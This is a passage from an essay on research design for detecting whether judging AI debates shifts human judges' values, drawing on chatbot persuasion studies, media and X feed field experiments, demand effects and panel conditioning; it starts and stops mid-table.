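| Effect of the chatbot | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Here the discussed ratings barely move after the conversation, and the undiscussed ratings later reach the same level. In the real data, the undiscussed ratings fell significantly more than the discussed ones over those two weeks (p = 0.033), so the gap narrowed and the chatbot's effect on high ratings shrank. Teng and colleagues don't report how the two sets compare in their change from first rating to follow-up, so we can't tell whether the effect disappeared. The analysis of low ratings involved only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

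### How other researchers have dealt with regression

Psychologists studying conformity have made the same mistake. In a popular experiment, people rated faces, saw a fictitious group's ratings and later rated the faces again. When someone's first rating was high, the group rating was usually lower, because the scale left little room for a higher one. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, repeated the procedure with 13 students but did not show them the group ratings. The students still appeared to conform to those ratings (p < 0.001). When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the effect disappeared.

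In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) showed the group ratings to half of their 54 participants and hid them from the rest. Both halves appeared to conform, but those who saw the ratings did so more, so some of the conformity was real. The researchers used the half who hadn't seen the ratings to estimate how much a rating of each size changes by itself, then subtracted that amount from the changes in the other half. Teng and colleagues could apply the same correction to their existing data, because each of the 47 people who returned rated four undiscussed acts at the start and again at follow-up.

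Choosing the direction of persuasion at random avoids this problem, because regression to the mean should then affect both groups equally. Lyu and colleagues did this, so the differences they found after two weeks are much better evidence of a lasting effect.

### Several waves before the first debate

Regression to the mean is a particular problem when testing whether debate brings opposing judges closer together. If a team sorts judges into two camps by a single answer about an immigration cap, the camps might average 7 and 3. With a correlation of 0.66 between answers and an overall average of 5, they will average about 6.3 and 3.7 the next time they answer, even if they haven't read any debates. The team could easily mistake this narrowing of the gap, from 4 points to 2.6, for an effect of the debates.

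The team can prevent this by sorting judges into camps on one wave and measuring change from a second. Most of the regression will have happened by the second wave, so the camps start at 6.3 and 3.7. If the camps are still at 6.3 and 3.7 after six months of debates, they haven't converged. A third wave before the programme would show whether the judges' views were already moving.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third wave gives another reason not to rely on people's first answers. The correlation between the second and third waves was 0.74, up from 0.66 between the first two, perhaps because people settle into a question after seeing it once. Participants who had changed a rating between the first two waves also had about three times the odds of changing it again, compared with those who hadn't. Most of the changes were therefore probably not settled changes of mind, and a team with only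 two waves couldn't have known that.

### Measuring more than the discussed cases

A panel also needs questions that the judges haven't debated, and both chatbot experiments are weak in this respect. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had discussed every dilemma used to score them. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants also said how severely each offender deserved to be punished. The chatbot had a modest effect on these answers immediately after the conversation, but the researchers detected no effect in the overall comparison two weeks later (p = 0.62). If a conversation changes how immoral an act seems but not how severely people think the offender should be punished, "foundational moral values" overstates what changed.

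General scales can test for wider change, but each has drawbacks. With ten dilemmas of each kind, the *U* of the invented person above has a standard error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is precise enough for comparing groups but not for monitoring one judge. Gawronski and Ng's method needs more dilemmas, at least 24, and gives separate scores for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to rules and preference for inaction. Over a month, the first two scores had test-retest correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but the correlation for preference for inaction was only 0.41. Researchers could use the inaction score to check for growing caution across a group, but not in individuals.

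The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite test-retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. The questionnaire probably suits political debates better than dilemmas about killing do. But a judge can keep agreeing that fairness matters while changing her mind about what is fair, so a steady score wouldn't rule out drift.

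A sensible panel would include one such scale, chosen to match the values at stake in the debates, along with transfer questions and some of the debated questions. A change in answers to the transfer questions would be evidence of drift even if scores on the general scale stayed the same.

### Waiting longer than two weeks

A two-week follow-up is too short to tell a fading change from a permanent one. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, about 58% of the gap in rule-based inclination remained after two weeks. If the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate, about 11% will remain after eight weeks. But people may quickly forget some of what they heard and keep the rest, in which case the figure could still be close to 58%.

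Ideally, a judge panel would include follow-ups two weeks, two months and six months after each judge stops work. Judges who are still working can't show how long a debate's effect lasts, because each new debate may renew the effect of the previous one.

### A persuader with no opponent

The chatbots in these experiments had an easier task than a debater does. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from the same principle 20 times in a row, and only the participant answered them. Teng and colleagues' chatbot had each person's rating and instructions to argue against it without revealing its aim. In a debate, an opponent can point out what an argument leaves out, and this seems to have protected the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

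Two skilled debaters can also largely cancel out each other's effects. If one raises a judge's rating by 0.5 points and the other lowers it by 0.45, the net change is only 0.05. The effects of one-sided chatbots are therefore likely to overestimate the effect of a single balanced debate. They may not overestimate the effect of a whole programme, because small changes can add up if they keep going in the same direction. That could happen if, for example, arguments from outcomes are easier to make persuasive than arguments from rules.

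People in both experiments could raise objections and get replies, which may make a chatbot more persuasive than a transcript. A debate judge mostly reads, and has to decide which side argued better. Having to decide might encourage her to keep some distance from the arguments, or it might commit her to the side she chose. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people either to judge debates or to read them without giving a verdict, then comparing the two groups' views a few weeks later.

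## Control groups over weeks of exposure: Fox News viewers and X users

The chatbot experiments exposed people to argument for a single session, but a debate judge would be exposed to it for months. Two field experiments come closer to that duration. In one, researchers paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American television network, to watch its more liberal rival CNN for four weeks. In the other, researchers paid users of the social network X to use only one of its two feeds for seven weeks. Both experiments had randomly chosen control groups, and together they show why it matters who is in a control group.

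### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran the television experiment in 2020 and published it in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They explained the design in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN, then invited them by letter to take a paid survey. In a second survey, people chose up to seven prime-time hours when they would be willing to watch CNN.

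That left 763 willing people. The researchers randomly chose about 40% of them and offered $15 for each hour of CNN they watched between 31 August and 25 September 2020, shortly before the presidential election. The rest received no offer but continued to answer surveys. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 92% of the participants called themselves Republicans.

To check that people were watching, Broockman and Kalla sent five surveys at random intervals during the month. The paid viewers' surveys included questions about the programmes they had agreed to watch, and viewers received the money only if they answered correctly. On average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right. They watched for an average of 5.8 hours a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022).

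Paid judges would also spend hours on political material, on a schedule, and read arguments they might otherwise avoid. Four weeks at 5.8 hours a week is about 23 hours, enough for about 125 debates of the length Rahman and colleagues used. Developers could check a judge's attention with similar questions, such as what one debater said about the cost of a policy. But these questions may also help people remember the arguments. If a study quizzes its judges and the real programme doesn't, the study may overestimate the drift.

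Broockman and Kalla's method of choosing a control group is worth copying. Everyone in it had been willing to watch CNN, so it differed from the treatment group only by chance before the payments began. Developers could recruit twice as many willing judges as they need and randomly assign half of them to the work. A control group from the general public would be less useful, because people who volunteer to read about abortion for hours may already be more interested in politics or more open to persuasion than most people.

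Broockman and Kalla also randomly assigned whole households, so people who shared a television were in the same group. Judges who live or work together should be in the same group too, because they may discuss their debates and expose each other to some of the arguments.

However, unlike debate judges, viewers don't have to decide who won. Truth or Fiction notes that the researchers didn't tell the paid viewers to give up Fox, so many of them probably heard both networks' accounts of the news that month, but at different times and without a direct exchange between the two.

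### What four weeks of CNN changed

Broockman and Kalla surveyed both groups three days after the payments ended and again about two months later. The table shows how the paid viewers differed from the control group before the effects faded, using results from Picot's interview and Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

| Measure | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|
| Belief that other countries had controlled the pandemic better | +6 points |
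| Belief that Joe Biden would end police funding | −6 points |
| Support for voting by mail | +7 points |
| Warmth towards Donald Trump, from 0 to 100 | −3 points |
| Agreement that Fox would discuss something bad Trump did | −0.20 standard deviations |
| Opinion of CNN | No detected effect |
| Party identification | No detected effect |
| Vote in the presidential election | No detected effect |

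The first two rows show factual beliefs about matters the networks covered differently. Support for voting by mail is a political view, but it may have risen because people learned that mail ballots are secure. Broockman and Kalla could have checked this by asking whether people would support voting by mail if it were as secure as voting in person.

Lempinen reports that attitudes to policing, climate change and race were largely unchanged. The experiment is therefore better evidence that weeks of unfamiliar news can teach people facts than that they can change people's values.

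It also led the paid viewers to give less importance to the subjects that Fox emphasised, and to rate COVID-19 as more important than the harm from racial protests. A debate programme could have a similar effect through its choice of questions. Suppose a judge supports both free speech and public safety. After a spring of debates about censorship, she may hold the same view of every law on speech but think free speech matters more than she used to. She may then decide differently when a later debate sets free speech against safety. A judge panel should therefore ask people to rank issues as well as give their opinions on them.

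Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the learning to partisan coverage filtering, their term for each network leaving out facts that would hurt its own side. The paid viewers heard about Trump's mistakes in the pandemic because CNN had a reason to report them and Fox didn't. An AI debater also has a reason to bring up what its opponent leaves out, so debate judges should hear more of the relevant facts than viewers of a single network do. But a fact that would help neither debater may never come up, even if it matters to the question.

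### Two months later

News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022) quotes the working paper as finding that the effects had "largely receded" two months later, when most of the paid viewers had gone back to their old habits. Kalla was more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine. He called the later data inconclusive, although many of the effects seemed to have gone.

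His caution is reasonable given the size of the experiment. With about 305 paid viewers and 458 controls, the difference between the two groups' percentages has a standard error of up to 3.7 points. Adjusting for people's answers before the experiment makes the estimate more precise, but an effect that had fallen from 6 points to 2 would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

It's also unclear why the effects faded. People may have forgotten what they had seen on CNN, or Fox may have persuaded them back. The experiment can't show which, because nearly everyone who stopped watching CNN returned to Fox. A judge who reads little political news outside work has no similar source to return to. If Fox caused the fading, her changed views might last much longer than the viewers' did.

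Temporary changes like these aren't value drift, but they could still affect training. A developer who collected verdicts from the paid viewers in late September would have trained a system on their changed beliefs, and the system wouldn't change back when the viewers did. A judge who works every week may also never get a two-month break for the effects to fade.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

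In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts, and X's software chose the order. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing the final survey, which 4,965 of them did.

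About 76% of the X users had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned half of each group to the other feed, so they could test the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

Posts in X's algorithmic feed were about 20% more likely to be conservative than posts in the chronological feed. They were also 27% more likely to come from political activists, but 58% less likely to come from news organisations.

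At the end of the seven weeks, people's average answers were:

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Republican priorities, from 0 to 100 | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
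| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The third column measures how much people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The fourth concerns the criminal investigations into Trump, and the last concerns the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Turning the algorithm on raised the priorities score by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share of people who called the investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (P = 0.004). The results came mainly from Republicans and independents,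 although the sample was too small to compare them reliably with Democrats.

Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these answers. The difference between the groups is fairly clear, though a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other wouldn't prove it on their own. If turning the algorithm off had undone the effect of turning it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. Instead it rose by 0.017, and the reported P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06.

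Gauthier and colleagues asked about Trump and Ukraine only at the end. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whose views changed. The people who turned the algorithm on may have become more conservative, or those who stayed on the chronological feed may have become more liberal as the investigations went on. A panel asked the same questions before and after can distinguish these possibilities.

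### Why turning the algorithm off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute their results to the algorithm changing which accounts people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had turned it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who follows an activist after seeing his posts in the algorithmic feed will also see them in the chronological one. In line with this, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as people who left it on.

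This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because nobody was assigned to turn the algorithm on for some weeks and then off. The evidence that the algorithm's effects persist comes from different people, who were already using it before the study began. They were somewhat younger than the chronological users, less likely to have a degree and less likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. Still, people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that the survey didn't measure. For instance, they may want more control over what they read and react more strongly when they lose it.

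The new accounts may explain only part of the persistence. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, less than the rise in either opinion in the table, although some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. People may also keep an opinion once they have formed it, and seven weeks with fewer conservative posts may give them little reason to reconsider.

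Either explanation could help account for an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

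The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people stop using the algorithmic feed, so it can't distinguish a lasting effect from no effect. Participants had used the feed before the experiment, and any earlier effect might have lasted. The X results don't prove that Meta's algorithms had such an effect, because X is a different platform with a different owner, and Meta's feeds may have had little influence on attitudes in the first place.

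Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether give some support to the explanation based on followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced political polarisation. People who leave stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow as well as posts the algorithm adds. But they also lose news, arguments with relatives and everything else on the site, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

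### Why former judges make a poor control group

Former judges could serve as an inexpensive control group. They are easy to find, resemble current judges and already know the surveys, but their views may still reflect the debates they judged.

Suppose judging changes a person's rating of some issue by *E* points, and a fraction *p* of the change remains when former judges take the survey. If the two groups are otherwise alike:

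**current judges − former judges = *E* − *pE* = (1 − *p*)*E***

A comparison between current and former judges is least able to detect lasting changes, which most clearly count as value drift. If judging raises support for limits on offensive speech by 1 point and the whole rise fades after people stop judging, the comparison correctly gives 1. If 58% remains, as it did two weeks after the conversations with the rules chatbot, the comparison gives only 0.42. If the whole rise is permanent, the comparison gives 0, and the developer may conclude that judging has no effect.

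The evidence doesn't give developers a single value of *p* for correcting the comparison. It seems to have been low for the Fox viewers after two months. For people who turned off X's algorithm, it may have been close to 1 after seven weeks, if Gauthier and colleagues are right that the algorithm had changed their views earlier. A drift study should also estimate *p* for debate judges.

Former judges also either chose to leave or were asked to. People who found the arguments upsetting may have left early, and people who enjoyed changing their minds may have stayed. Current and former judges could therefore have different views even if judging had no effect.

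Control judges should therefore be people who have never judged AI debates. Recruiters need to ask about this directly, because someone who has never worked for one developer may have spent a year judging debates for another. On X, for example, Gauthier and colleagues knew which feed people were using when the study began, but some of those on the chronological feed could have used the algorithmic one before. If the algorithmic feed's effect had lasted, the study would have underestimated how it affects someone who has never used it.

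Former judges are still useful for measuring how long changes last. Researchers could randomly select some judges to stop after three months while others continue, then survey both groups along with people who have never judged. The difference between the judges who stopped and the people who never judged would show how much of the change remained. Neither the X experiment nor the Meta one included this comparison.

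These surveys should also ask what people read. A judge who becomes interested in farm animals during a debate might subscribe to an animal welfare newsletter and keep reading it after she leaves the job. The newsletter would then maintain or increase the change in her views, much as the accounts people followed may have done on X. That would still be an effect of judging, even though she had stopped reading debates long before.

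### Stable party identity, changing opinions

In both experiments, asking people which party they identify with, and how strongly, would have missed the changes. Many political surveys include this question, and its brevity and familiarity make it tempting for monitoring judges.

The Fox viewers' party identification didn't shift, even though their views on the pandemic and postal voting did. On X, turning the algorithm on changed a combined measure of partisanship and hostility towards the other party by −0.004 standard deviations (P = 0.824). The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03, which is precise enough to rule out a change even a third as large as the 0.12 change in views on policies and current events.

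Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship is too rigid to change much in a short time. It also reflects many opinions, along with family, religion and habit. A lifelong Republican who starts to support postal voting has little reason to stop calling herself a Republican.

Changes on different issues can also cancel out. A judge might become more willing to restrict offensive speech, which is a more liberal position in America, and less willing to admit immigrants, which is a more conservative one. She might still place herself at the same point between the parties.

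Combining many issues into one index, as Gauthier and colleagues did, could hide this judge's changes too, because debates on different subjects may shift its opinions in different directions. The index suited their experiment because the algorithm shifted most opinions in the same direction. It also let them run a single test, which avoided the false positives that come from testing many questions separately. With 20 unrelated questions and a 5% significance level, about one will appear to show an effect by chance. A drift study would do better to choose a few important issues in advance and test each one, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

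The party question is still worth asking, because if judges did change parties, that would be strong evidence of a broad shift in their politics.

The narrow interval for partisanship also shows why it helps to survey people before an experiment. Gauthier and colleagues measured partisanship both before and after theirs, so they could remove much of the existing variation between people. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces the standard error by 40%. That is roughly the same as having nearly three times as many participants, and it requires only one more survey.

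### An offer of judging work and the work itself

Some people in a study don't do their assigned task. In the X experiment, 85.4% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension, the figure was 89.2%. In a judge study, some people will accept the job and then never read a debate.

Comparing only the people who did the work with the control group can be badly misleading. In an invented example, researchers randomly offer judging work to 100 people and not to another 100. Of the first group, 80 take the job and 20 never start. Those 20 are strong defenders of free speech who dislike the subject matter. The control group contains 20 similar people, but researchers can't identify them because they receive no offer. Judging raises support for limits on offensive speech by 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

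| Group | 80 people who would take the job | 20 people who wouldn't | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the work | 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Not offered the work | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

If the researchers compare the 80 working judges with the whole control group, they get 5.5 − 4.6 = 0.9, almost twice the true effect. The whole error comes from including the free-speech defenders only in the control group, which lowers its average from 5.0 to 4.6.

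Comparing all 100 with all 100 avoids this error. The difference of 0.4 is the effect of assignment, which researchers also call the intention-to-treat effect. It is smaller than the effect of judging because 20 of the people in the first group never judged anything. To estimate the effect of receiving the exposure, the researchers divide by the difference in how many people received it:

**effect of judging = effect of assignment / (share who judged in the offered group − share who judged in the control group)**

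In the example this is 0.4 / (0.8 − 0) = 0.5, which is correct. The estimate applies to people who judge if they receive an offer and don't otherwise. It doesn't measure how judging would have affected the 20 who never started, who might have been much harder to persuade.

The calculation also assumes that the offer has no effect on people who don't take the job. This assumption could fail if everyone who receives an offer first attends a training day with sample debates, because the debates might change the views of the 20 who never start. The researchers can avoid the problem by drawing lots after the training, so that both groups attend.

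The same formula applies to the X experiment, where Gauthier and colleagues counted people who didn't comply as having used the other feed throughout. If 85.4% complied in every group, the share using the algorithmic feed was 85.4% among those assigned to it and 14.6% among the rest, a difference of 70.8 points. The 5.5-point effect of assignment on views of the Trump investigations would then imply an effect of use of 5.5 / 0.708, or about 7.8 points. With the 89.2% compliance from the browser extension, it would be about 7.0. Gauthier and colleagues call their estimates of the two effects very similar. The estimates support the same conclusions, but on these figures the effect of using the feed would be 30 to 40% larger than the effect of assignment.

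Both effects are worth reporting in a study of debate judges. The effect of assignment is the safer test of whether judging changes anyone's views, because it compares the groups as the researchers assigned them. The effect of judging is more relevant to training, since people who never judge contribute no verdicts. But that estimate weights all judges equally, while someone who judged a thousand debates would contribute far more verdicts to the training data than someone who judged ten. If the busiest judges drift most, the training signal will shift more than the average judge does.

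## How being studied changes the answers

Random assignment makes the groups in a study comparable, but researchers still depend on what people tell them. A judge who suspects that the researchers are looking for changes in her views may answer differently because of what she thinks they want. This is called a demand effect. She may also answer differently because she has taken the survey before, which is called panel conditioning. Both could have affected answers in the two moral chatbot experiments, where people judged the same cases several times.

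### Telling people what the researchers want

Researchers usually can't tell what participants have guessed about a study. To find out how much a guess could matter, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told people outright which way to answer. Their seven online experiments covered 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 people. In one task, the dictator game, each person divided a dollar with a stranger. Before dividing it, some read that the researchers expected participants to give more than they normally would, while others read that they were expected to give less. In a stronger version, people read that they would "do us a favor" by giving more, or by giving less.

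| Instruction | Average gift after "more" | Average gift after "less" | Gap in standard deviations | Average gap across the 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' expectation | 38.2% | 31.8% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| A favour to the researchers | 43.4% | 25.1% | 0.69 | 0.6 |

These gaps put limits on the bias. If an explicit instruction influences people at least as strongly as their own guesses about what the researchers want, then what they would give if they weren't trying to please anyone lies between the two averages. With the milder instruction, that is between 31.8% and 38.2%. The method also requires most people to comply with the instruction rather than defy it. De Quidt and colleagues checked this with 999 people who did a task twice and read the "favor" instruction only the second time. About 65% changed their behavior in the direction the researchers asked, 30% didn't change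 it and 5% changed it in the opposite direction. The researchers had no direct way to check whether the instruction was stronger than people's own guesses.

The same reasoning gives limits for the effect of a treatment:

**lowest effect = treated people after "less" − untreated people after "more"**

**highest effect = treated people after "more" − untreated people after "less"**

In another task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Paying them one cent per 100 points raised their scores by 0.69 standard deviations. The limits on the true effect were 0.67 and 0.75 with the milder instruction, and 0.23 and 1.21 with the request for a favour. Even strong demand couldn't account for the whole effect of pay, but the true effect could have been as small as a third of the measured one.

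### Revealing the hypothesis of a survey experiment

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found almost nothing. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in five surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, people read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and said whether they would allow it. For some readers, the article emphasised the group's right to free speech, which normally raises support for the rally. Before the article, the researchers told some people what they were testing and told others nothing. They then calculated:

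**demand effect = treatment effect among people who knew the hypothesis − treatment effect among people who hadn't been told it**

The experiments found no sign that telling participants the hypothesis made their answers more likely to support it. One survey gave some people one prediction and others the opposite, and their answers did not detectably differ.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5, although the second increase was borderline significant. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus had no detectable effect.

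Some people might have guessed the hypothesis without help. To check, Mummolo and Peterson compared people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment with people who hadn't. The treatment effect in the next experiment was 6 points larger among the correct guessers, who made up about 38% of the sample. From this, the researchers estimated that demand might inflate a typical result by two or three points. They call their assumptions conservative, but they treat the 6-point difference as exact. Its standard error was 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14. At the top of that range, the inflation would be about 5 points.

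### Why the results differ

The two teams measured different things. A participant who reads that the researchers expect generous gifts knows which answer would please them. If she reads instead that a free-speech article should raise support for a rally, she has to work out which article she received and how readers of the other one would answer, and she may not bother.

Demand can also change everyone's answers without changing the difference between groups:

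**measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the control group**

If demand raises both groups' answers by 0.13 standard deviations, the last two terms cancel. This is why de Quidt and colleagues could find a gap in people's answers while Mummolo and Peterson found no change in treatment effects.

The strength of the incentive also matters. In both studies, merely telling participants what the researchers expected had little effect, but asking them for a favour or offering them money sometimes had a large one. De Quidt and colleagues consider Mummolo and Peterson's results consistent with their own.

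Inattention may explain some of the rest. In Mummolo and Peterson's first survey, stating the hypothesis raised the share of people who could later identify it by only 14 to 19 percentage points. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses the objection that people who ignore the questions will also ignore the hypothesis. De Quidt and colleagues found some support for this in a sample representative of the American population. About 65% failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to the instructions.

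But inattention can't be the whole explanation. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis before a dictator game, a moral dilemma or an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. This changed what those participants believed the researchers were testing, but their answers stayed much the same. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that the likely bias is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

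That is reassuring for short surveys of strangers, but a debate judge works for the same developer for months, reads carefully for a living and may want her contract renewed. She is more like the people who could earn a bonus, so it would be unwise to assume demand effects will be small.

### The wish to appear consistent

Suppose a developer pays judges a bonus for agreeing with their own earlier verdicts, or the judges believe that it does. A judge who gave an anchor item a 4 in January may remember this in June and give it a 4 again, even though she now thinks it deserves a 6. Even without a bonus, she may worry that changing her answer will make her look unreliable.

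A judge who knows that the study tests whether AI debate changes people's values may look for changes in herself and exaggerate them. A control judge is less likely to do this because she hasn't read any debates that could have changed her.

Return to the example in which judges' support for limits on offensive speech really rose by 1.2 points and control judges' support rose by 0.7:

| What people report | Judges' change | Control judges' change | Estimated effect of judging |
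|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Judges report half their change | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Both groups report half their change | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Judges add 0.3 points | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The third row shows that equal pressure on both groups doesn't necessarily cancel out. If everyone hides half of their change, the measured effect will be half the true effect. Paying control judges the same bonus for consistency would therefore make the comparison fairer but would still hide drift.

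The dictator game and the other tasks give a rough idea of how large these biases could be. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap of 0.13 standard deviations under mild demand is about 0.3 points, and the gap of 0.6 under the request for a favour is 1.2 points. The true effect of judging in the example is only 0.5 points, so mild demand would distort it somewhat, and demand as strong as the request for a favour could hide it or more than double it.

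The simplest precaution is not to pay judges for repeating their earlier answers. The developer can quiz them instead, as in the CNN experiment, though it then loses an easy way to identify careless judges. It can also tell judges that some people's views change and some people's don't, and that neither affects their pay. Judges who are given a vague description of the study, such as "research on how people judge arguments", have less to act on than judges who are told the hypothesis. But the vagueness is an ethical problem if a judge would have refused the job if she had known it might change her values.

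### Panel conditioning in the General Social Survey

The General Social Survey, or GSS, has long questioned Americans about subjects such as religion, race and government spending. For many years it used a new sample each time. Smith and Son (2010), in *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change*, describe its move to overlapping panels, in which interviewers return to each sample twice at two-year intervals:

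| Sample | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited in 2006 | First interview | Second interview | Third interview |
| Recruited in 2008 | | First interview | Second interview |
| Recruited in 2010 | | | First interview |

Each new sample had a target of 2,000 people. In 2008, interviewers asked the same questions of people who had answered before and people who hadn't. Both groups had lived through the same events, so those events can't explain a difference in their answers.

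Dropout, however, can make the two groups' answers differ. If people who distrust the government are more likely to refuse a second interview, the returning group will look more trusting than the new one, even if the first interview changed nobody's mind. One solution is to keep only those members of the 2008 sample who also took part in 2010. Both groups then consist of people who were willing to be interviewed twice, but only one group had been interviewed before 2008.

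Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, used the records from all three years and tried to rule out selective dropout. They found "convincing evidence" that conditioning affected answers to at least some of the questions, even though the interviews were two years apart. Debate judges might answer a survey every month or two, so they would have more opportunity to remember it.

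Conditioning is plausible on questions where one answer is embarrassing. Someone who tells an interviewer that she would object to a neighbour of another race may be uncomfortable with her own answer. By the next interview she may have changed her mind or decided to keep her opinion to herself. A drift study has the same difficulty with questions about offensive speech or immigration.

Comparisons like this also miss small effects, so a question that passes could still be affected. With 1,500 people in each group, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the true difference would have to be about 5 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing hundreds of questions also produces false alarms, so a question that fails might not be affected.

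Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, however, reports little evidence that conditioning distorts estimates from the center's national panel. The effect probably depends on the questions and on how people take the survey, so a developer can't use either result to decide how much to correct its own judges' answers.

NORC, which runs the GSS, explains that conditioning can make answers better or worse. People who have had time to think about a subject may answer more accurately. But they may also learn that saying "yes" leads to further questions and start saying "no" to finish sooner. A drift study can avoid that problem by asking everyone the same number of questions whatever they answer. It can't prevent people from thinking about the survey afterwards, and if this changes their views, the change is real even though no debate caused it.

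### Whether a first survey changes the effect of judging

Subtracting the control judges' change removes conditioning that affects both groups equally, but a survey could also change how judges respond to debates. After answering a question about hate speech in January, a judge may pay more attention to arguments about it in February. Answering may also commit her to a position and make her harder to persuade. Control judges can't reveal either effect because they read no debates.

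Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested whether asking about an outcome before a treatment alters the treatment's effect. They compared ordinary survey experiments, which ask only afterwards, with versions that ask both before and after. In six experiments, the earlier question made the estimates more precise without noticeably changing the effects. They recommended asking beforehand whenever possible.

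*Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, a 2025 paper, objects that all six experiments used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw report a larger partial replication in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. They varied the design of six classic experiments and ran each in three samples of American adults, totaling 13,163 people. The title of a later version, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, is a fair indication of their conclusion.

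So a January survey is probably worth having. It also makes the study more precise, as the earlier survey did for partisanship in the X experiment. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that extra questions can offset such gains by reducing the sample. At a correlation of 0.8, the study would become less precise only if the January survey drove away almost two-thirds of the participants. But losing even a few could bias the results if they held unusual views.

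These experiments involve brief treatments, such as reading an article, so they can't show whether a survey in January affects how someone responds to five months of debates.

### The Solomon four-group design

A design named after the psychologist Richard Solomon can test this directly. For debate judges, it would work as follows:

1. Recruit people who are willing to judge debates and randomly divide them into groups A, B, C and D.
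2. In January, survey only groups A and B.
3. From January to June, have groups A and C judge debates.
4. In June, survey all four groups.

Here are some invented average answers about limits on offensive speech:

| Group | January survey | Judges debates | January average | June average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
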